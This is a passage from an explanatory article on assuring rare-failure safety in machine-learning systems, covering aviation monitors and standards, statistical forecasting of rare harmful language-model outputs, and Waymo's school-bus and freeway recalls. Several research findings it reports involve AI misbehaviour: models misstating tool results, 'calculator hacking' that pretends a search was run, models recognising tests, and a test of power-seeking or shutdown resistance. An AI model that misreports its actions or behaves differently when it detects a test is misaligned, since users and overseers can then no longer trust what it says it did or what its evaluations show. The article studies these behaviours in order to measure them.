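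Some false alarms come from differences that are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and becomes uncertain under black ones. They also criticise studies that treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". An unfamiliar input may be harmless, and rejecting a harmless input only reduces the system's availability.

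Monitors also take processing time. In Pai's example, the aircraft has about 1.2 seconds to detect a sign. If a monitor shared the network's computer and doubled the processing time, the network would process six images in that period instead of 12. If the component still had to detect the sign in at least half the images, a network that misses 10% of images independently would miss about 1.3 signs in 1,000, more than six times the limit. Requiring only two detections out of six would bring the miss rate back within the limit but cause more false warnings. A faster computer might avoid this trade-off, if the aircraft has the space, power and cooling for it.

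For this kind of planning, engineers need the worst-case execution time, the longest that the monitor can ever take on that computer, rather than the average, because one image that takes too long to process can delay a warning. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. They also report that some methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, such as combining the predictions of several networks, are not adequate for most safety-critical systems during operation, though they can be useful for testing before release.

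### What European aviation rules require so far

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposals on AI but has not yet turned them into final rules. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their supervision. Pai says the concept paper doesn't explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective, which he tries to do in his own paper.

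In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that includes Article 15's robustness duty. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA also issued a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The consultation on that draft ended on 12 August, according to EASA (2026).

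EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. It says developers should show that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, and link the evidence on robustness and performance to the aircraft's safety assessment. It doesn't prescribe a failure rate for networks or a method for calculating one.

Two industry bodies are jointly writing a more detailed process standard. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, an engineering association based in the United States, calls it ARP6983. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. Pai says that parts of his work have informed the standard.

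The committee opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. In slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed the standard as under development. For now, EASA advises aviation authorities to hold early, non-binding technical discussions with companies, so that the two sides don't discover late in certification that they expected different evidence.

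## Forecasting rare harmful outputs of language models before release

The network in Pai's example encounters two signs per flight and always gives the same answer to the same image. But a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, composes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Widely used models also receive billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. A harmful behaviour that never appeared in testing can therefore appear soon after release, even if the model and the kinds of query stay the same.

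### From one query to a million

Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn answer to query x is harmful, as decided by a judge, which is usually another language model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call q(x) the query's risk. Choose a risk threshold τ, and let s be the share of queries in actual use whose risk exceeds it. As with a clean test record, n independent queries all stay within the threshold with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so

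P(at least one of n queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Suppose one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold. A test set of 10,000 queries then has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such query (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), while a million deployed queries have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. Testers may also miss a risky query that is in the test set. If the query has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer and they sample one answer, they will see a harmless one 90% of the time.

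Small risks also add up over many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues use this example but approximate the chance as 1, which is the expected number of harmful answers.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If testers record only whether each answer was harmful, a clean test of n queries gives them the 3/n bound and nothing more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of the same queries by measuring the risk of each one. A query with a risk of one in 1,000 is a near miss. The way risk rises among the worst near misses gives some indication of what a larger set of queries would contain. Their method has five steps:

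1. Estimate the risk q of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each risk into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with the risk and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one record S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
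4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a risk.

The result is the level of risk that one query in n is expected to exceed. Jones and colleagues use it as their forecast of the highest risk among n queries.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the risk by the same factor. Suppose, with invented figures and only two points instead of ten, that one test query in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of three-quarters, so the next exponents are 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27:

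| One query in | Has a risk of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest-risk queries. If the second measured risk were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 5.4% to 1.4%. Fitting ten points makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which queries are in the test set.

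The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with how language models improve during training, and leave testing the other two types to later work. Littlewood and Strigini argued that an observer can draw conclusions beyond what a test shows only by starting with strong beliefs. The forecast relies on one such belief, that the line stays straight beyond the data.

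### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They ran the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and made forecasts from small random subsets. In most tests they calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, instead of sampling answers. This takes far less computing but ignores every other way of giving the same information.

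They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and so extrapolates from typical queries, not from the riskiest ones. The study reports errors as powers of ten, converted here into factors:

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
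| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts for the worst query used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 47-fold average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. A developer can't tell from a single forecast whether it is within a factor of ten of the true value.

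The direction of the error also matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the baseline's were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But the worst of n queries exceeds the one-in-n level about 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of that level would be too low that often. The extreme-value method is therefore more biased toward high forecasts than a comparison of 34% with 50% suggests.

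A smaller experiment used 100 to 500 real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. When every test query had a risk below 50% but a deployed query exceeded 50%, the method gave a warning 75% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether a developer's standing instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could lead it to choose actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Across 100,000 sets of instructions, the forecasts for the worst set were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. However, the model only chose between two written options, and it may act differently when it has to decide for itself what to do.

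The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than their test sets. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice the tested distance on a logarithmic scale. They also note that in one application the forecasts overestimate more as they extrapolate further.

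### Measuring a one-in-10,000 risk with 500 answers

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting when rare failures will emerge at scale from estimating the probability of one particular rare event. The first step of such a forecast is to estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer. If that probability is one in 10,000, testers who sample 10,000 answers to the query still have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

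Angell and colleagues first showed how much testers miss when they look at one answer per query. They put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, StrongREJECT, to five openly available models. This table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
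| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column requires a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's figure is 17.9%, so the judge probably makes this mistake at most about once in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, but the rate could differ for other models. Angell and colleagues list the judge's fallibility as a limitation of their method.

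To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per query, they use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from a variant of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model and r(y) its probability under the variant, the estimate from k answers is

q ≈ (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/r(yᵢ),

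where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the variant gives it with probability one half. In 500 answers from each model, testers would most likely see no harmful ones from the original and about 250 from the variant. Each of those 250 has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability of giving the harmful answer.

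Real models can give many different harmful answers, and the weights vary widely. If the variant rarely produces a harmful answer that the original gives, most runs will miss that answer and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore use a tenth of the queries to choose the variant that should give the steadiest estimates. They need access to the model's internal values, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

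Their estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The savings were similar for flattering the user and inventing facts, which ordinary questions can trigger. They were largest where the behaviour was rarest. But the comparison left out queries for which 10,000 direct answers contained no harmful ones, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. One published estimate for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

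### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues asked Grok 3 for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The estimated risk often changed by several powers of ten, although the meaning stayed about the same. One request had an estimated risk of five in a trillion, while its riskiest paraphrase had an estimated risk of 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling supported this pattern. With 100 answers per query, Llama 3.1 gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a sample of the original requests, and to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest paraphrase of each.

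A low risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request as a whole, so a forecast has to cover the range of wordings people use. To make such a forecast, Angell and colleagues estimated the distribution of risks from a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and put it into the formula for n queries. The predictions closely matched the other 70% at several risk thresholds.

This was a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran. The second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, so the method had to extrapolate very little. The groups were also closely related. If the researchers split the paraphrases individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups. A stricter test would keep all paraphrases of a request in the same group, as Dario and colleagues did with their images of each runway.

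### Whether deployed queries resemble tested ones

Both studies assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also makes this assumption. It builds extreme-value forecasting into a model's training by randomly splitting each set of tasks into a small set for fitting and a larger set that represents deployment. The random split makes the two sets similar, but queries in actual use may differ from the test queries.

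In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, and found that the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of queries. They say the estimates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but should not be read as rates in deployment.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether past conversations could be used to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted how often it showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in actual use. The study covers four GPT-5-series models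 and about 1.3 million conversations, but excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and software developers' direct use of the models.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
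| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Its forecast rate was 21 times too low. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, but they beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers settled on the final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. An earlier set, registered before release, did not beat the assumption of no change either.

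Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by also running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The change in queries between the two models caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as the software used to generate answers. Faults in the software that serves a model can create the same kind of mismatch. The assumption about queries therefore held up reasonably well, though the study tested only fairly common behaviours on successive versions of one chatbot.

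The average forecasting error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold when the researchers used older queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Artificial test queries have a further disadvantage because models can often recognise them. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on that test will be too low.

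These results may not extend to the rarest failures, because nearly all the rates in the study were above one in 100,000. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. In its post on the method, OpenAI says traditional targeted tests are better for rare but severe risks.

### When users adapt or the model changes

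A small change in the mix of queries can greatly change how many are risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that one query in 1,000 comes from someone seeking harmful answers, and that only 1% of those queries, and no others, exceed the risk threshold. Then one query in 100,000 exceeds it. If these users learn from refusals and share what they learn until half of their queries exceed the threshold, the rate rises to one in 2,000. The other 99.9% of queries have not changed, so comparing average traffic before and after would show almost no difference.

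The formula for n queries also stops working when people copy a successful query and send many risky ones close together, because it assumes that queries are independent. Jones and colleagues tested only queries that did not adapt to the model's answers, and they left distribution shift to later work.

A new model version changes the risk of every query, even if users behave as before, so measurements of rare harmful outputs from an old model do not carry over to its successor. The rate of hateful content in ChatGPT was 11.4 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. The simulations predicted the direction of all three changes, but only because the researchers ran each new model.

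New abilities are hard to forecast because old conversations contain no requests for them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about abilities that appear suddenly. Models that edit files or send requests over a network are also hard to simulate, because an unreleased model could damage live systems during a test. The researchers therefore had another model imitate those systems' responses in about 120,000 internal programming sessions. At first, a detector model mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

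### A forecast as a release requirement

A forecast becomes a requirement when the developer adds an acceptance level and says what happens if the forecast is wrong. With illustrative figures, it might read:

> Release 3.1 of the chat model, with its production instructions and filters, shall include extremist propaganda in at most 2,000 of its first 100 million answers to consumers, as judged by grader version 7. Before release, the 95% upper limit of the forecast shall not exceed 2,000. After release, the developer shall grade 150,000 randomly chosen answers a day and return to release 3.0 if eight or more in one day contain extremist propaganda.

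The acceptance level is two per 100,000 answers. OpenAI's forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, which would have met that level, but the actual rate was 4.6. The upper limit therefore has to allow for the errors of earlier forecasts as well as the sample size. If forecasts can be five times too low, the simulated rate has to be below 0.4 per 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this requires 750,000 simulated answers with no extremist propaganda. A fivefold margin would still not have covered the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

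The monitoring trigger needs a margin too. At exactly the permitted rate, the daily sample would contain three offending answers on average, and would reach the trigger of eight on about one day in 84. The daily chance of reaching it would be about 26% if the true rate were double the limit, and 98% if it were five times the limit. A lower trigger would react sooner but raise more false alarms, and Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often vary more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

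Sampling works only for harms that a developer can tolerate in some number. If this service gives 10 million answers a day, and offending answers occur at five times the permitted rate, it will give about 1,000 of them on the first day. For a harm so severe that even one case is unacceptable, the requirement would have to limit the chance of any risky query occurring, for example to 5% over the first 100 million queries. The formula then allows at most one query in about two billion to exceed the risk threshold. Showing that directly would take nearly six billion test queries. A forecast from 10,000 queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of about 200,000, far beyond the range in which Jones and colleagues checked their line.

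The trigger for such a harm also has to go off before the first case. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest query risk in live traffic and using it to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. A developer could set the trigger to go off when the forecast risk reaches a chosen level, before any harmful answer has appeared. Live traffic would also include queries from users who had adapted, but only after they had started sending them.

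OpenAI's study already contains several parts of such a requirement. The researchers fixed the categories and graders in advance, registered their forecasts and checked them against actual use. But they set no acceptance level, and said only that the estimates can inform the decision to release. The study's one numerical threshold, 0.003%, is a detection limit, the rate at which they expected their audit to notice a new kind of misbehaviour. At that rate, their 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples, and they assumed the audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times. They measured GPT-5.4's actual use for two weeks, starting a week after its release, which is soon enough to check a forecast but too late for a trigger meant to stop a bad release.

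## Waymo and stopped school buses

OpenAI could choose which kinds of misbehaviour to count, and it set no limit on any of them. Companies that run driverless cars have less freedom, because traffic law already sets many of their requirements. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, all 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, the hinged stop sign on its side. Cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, broke this rule repeatedly in the autumn of 2025, and again after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it.

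### From a street in Atlanta to a recall

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the document that opened the investigation, notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

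Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In November, the Austin school district in Texas sent Waymo a letter listing 19 cases since the start of the school year. GovTech reported that in one of them, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

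The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

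Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled cars and had already updated their software between 5 and 17 November, so the recall didn't take any of them off the road. Its account of the events is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers have to file. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes. They traced the first known case to 22 September, when Waymo's monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then driving on. Waymo doesn't say where this happened, and it may not be the Atlanta incident, in which the car stopped first.

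Waymo therefore had a record of the first case on the day it happened, but needed eight weeks to recognise the pattern, write a fix and install it on every car. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

### The fault that Waymo disclosed

Waymo's software had for some time included a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, without causing the problem. A new release, dated 20 August and widely installed by mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road while the bus was still loading or unloading.

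The fault came from a conflict between two requirements, staying stopped for a school bus and not blocking one. The software gave the second priority over the first, but this did no visible harm until engineers changed a different part of the system. Tests of the new prediction method alone could have shown an improvement and still missed the problem. The November update reversed the priority, so a car no longer leaves a stopped school bus to avoid blocking it.

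This explanation covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 5 December, Austin had counted 20 illegal passes and Atlanta six. Not every pass leads to a citation, so the difference doesn't prove a second fault. But Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release Waymo blames, so at least one of those passes needs another explanation.

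### Violations after the update

The Austin district said at least five violations followed the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo installed the update over 12 days, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. A district spokesman told CBS News that the 20th citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Waymo also tested with real buses. A trade article included in testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour session in a car park with two Waymo cars and seven school buses. The man who supplied the buses said that "another two or three violations" followed the session. Such a test is too small to find a rare fault reliably. If a car fails once in 250 encounters, testers need about 750 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

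The best-documented case after the update happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, and it had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash. The NTSB is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

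Remote assistance is a fallback, but in this case it caused the violation. The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. A requirement limited to the onboard software would not have covered this failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* lists it as RQ26006 and dates the remedy to 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" that date. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and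 had received no citations since March 2026.

### Waymo's crash record

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He also said that the November update had made them better than humans around school buses.

The latest crash figures come from Waymo itself. They cover about 271 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance:

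| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied human crashes | Implied Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Pedestrian injury | 93% | 86 | 92 | 6 |

The last two columns come from dividing the published figures. Because there were only about three serious crashes, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 85% to 99% for the true reduction.

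The figures for human drivers are estimates. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo starts from police reports and applies a 32% correction to injury crashes, because some go unreported. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. The comparison covers only city streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways.

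Independent researchers have found a similar advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, however, the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers. All of these miles were driven before the August 2025 software release, so the study does not cover that release.

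Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a warning from the institute's president, David Harkey, that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. In the same article, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that dashboards of averages can make unusual cases seem less important. The school bus incidents show how this happens, even if all the averages are correct.

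### How both records can be true

An illegal pass adds to the crash figures only if it ends in a crash. The number of injury crashes from this cause is

miles driven × stopped buses per mile × share passed illegally × share of illegal passes that injure someone.

Waymo's public crash data don't include the second factor. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, and that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures someone. In 271 million miles, the fleet would meet about 54,000 stopped buses. If it passed 0.4% of them illegally, it would commit about 220 violations and most likely injure no one.

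Under the same assumptions, a fleet that never stopped for a school bus would cause about 54 injury crashes. That would raise Waymo's total from about 185 to 239 and lower its advantage over human drivers from 82% to 77%. Waymo could still truthfully say that its cars were much safer than human drivers overall, even though none of them would stop for a school bus letting children off.

For the same reason, Waymo's report of no collisions connected with the fault is weak evidence. If the 12 cited passes are treated as independent trials, it shows only that the chance of a collision per pass was below about 22%.

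Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on this measure is more relevant than comparing overall crash rates, but it may set a low standard. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car did. The law requires every driver to stop, even when others don't.

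### How many clean encounters would verify a fix

The law allows no violations, but no number of violation-free encounters with stopped school buses can verify that the rate is exactly zero. Regulators could instead ask for evidence of a stated improvement. A tenfold improvement is a useful example, though Waymo has not claimed one.

Let p be the share of stopped buses that cars passed illegally with the old software. A tenfold improvement means a rate of at most p/10. By the 3/n rule, n independent encounters without a violation are enough if

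3/n ≤ p/10, or n ≥ 30/p.

The new software has to go without a violation for as many encounters as would have produced 30 violations with the old software.

Finding p requires the number of encounters. NHTSA asked for it in December 2025, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. The table below uses assumed exposures instead. It takes the 12 citations, which fall within a period of 51 days, and two million miles a week, or 14.6 million miles in total:

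| Assumed miles per stopped bus | Encounters in 51 days | Violation rate | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14,600 | 0.08% | 36,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,900 | 0.4% | 7,300 |
| 50,000 | 290 | 4% | 730 |

The number of encounters varies fifty-fold, but the time needed is the same in every row. If 12 violations took 51 days, 30 would take about 18 weeks of term time at the same mileage. Allowing for chance in the original count of 12 raises this to about 21 weeks. Software that was exactly ten times better would have only a 5% chance of completing 18 weeks without a violation, while software a hundred times better would have about a 74% chance.

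Austin reported three violations after the update, one before 5 December and two in January. With that many, the fleet would need about 47 weeks of term time, more than a school year, to support a claim of a tenfold improvement.

NHTSA said that most incidents came after the remedy date, but the period after that date was much longer, so the rate per bus encountered may still have fallen. The update was finished 13 weeks after the faulty software was released. Assuming 36 weeks of term in the following year, and mileage that stayed the same or doubled, the fleet met roughly three to six times as many buses after the update as before it. If more than half of the incidents came in the second period, the average rate fell by less than a factor of six, unless people began reporting a larger share of incidents.

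Waymo's more recent record looks better. The company added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or nearly four million a week. If schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, a period without citations at that weekly mileage would be long enough to support a tenfold fall from the autumn of 2025. But Waymo starts counting after its last citation, which would make any record look better, and passing a stopped bus leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Waymo also kept changing its software, so a summer and autumn without citations may be evidence that a later version works, but not that the recall remedy did.

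### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls over conditions its cars handled badly. Both times, it first responded by narrowing the cars' operational design domain (ODD).

The first concerned flooding. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, a final remedy was still in development.

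The second recall concerned construction work on freeways and covers 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

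| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed fault | Drives on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Slows for deep water but may not stop | Gives priority to avoiding other hazards, or fails to recognise the zone |
| First measure | Software update | Limits based on weather and maps | Restrictions on freeway driving |
| Later events | More violations | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May | Cars entered closed lanes again in November |

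In all three cases, a car could detect the danger and still make the wrong decision. Requirements that cover only detection, as most of SMIRK's do, would not have caught these failures.

Narrowing the operational design domain takes effect quickly and doesn't require engineers to understand the fault first. But it works only if the system can reliably detect when a car is about to leave the permitted conditions. A map is enough to detect an approaching freeway, but avoiding floods requires Waymo to predict where water will collect. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April limits evidently hadn't kept them out of all flooded areas.

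Austin's request that Waymo stop operating during school travel times was also a proposal to narrow the ODD, and it would have been simple to enforce with a clock. Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day. It chose to rely on its software update instead.

The freeway restriction protected road workers only while it was in force. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, more than four months after every car had received the software remedy. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo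 suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued testing with trained specialists at the wheel and said the recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

### Treating a failure as a counterexample

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a method called REAL for deciding what to change after such a failure. It starts from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

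D, S ⊨ R.

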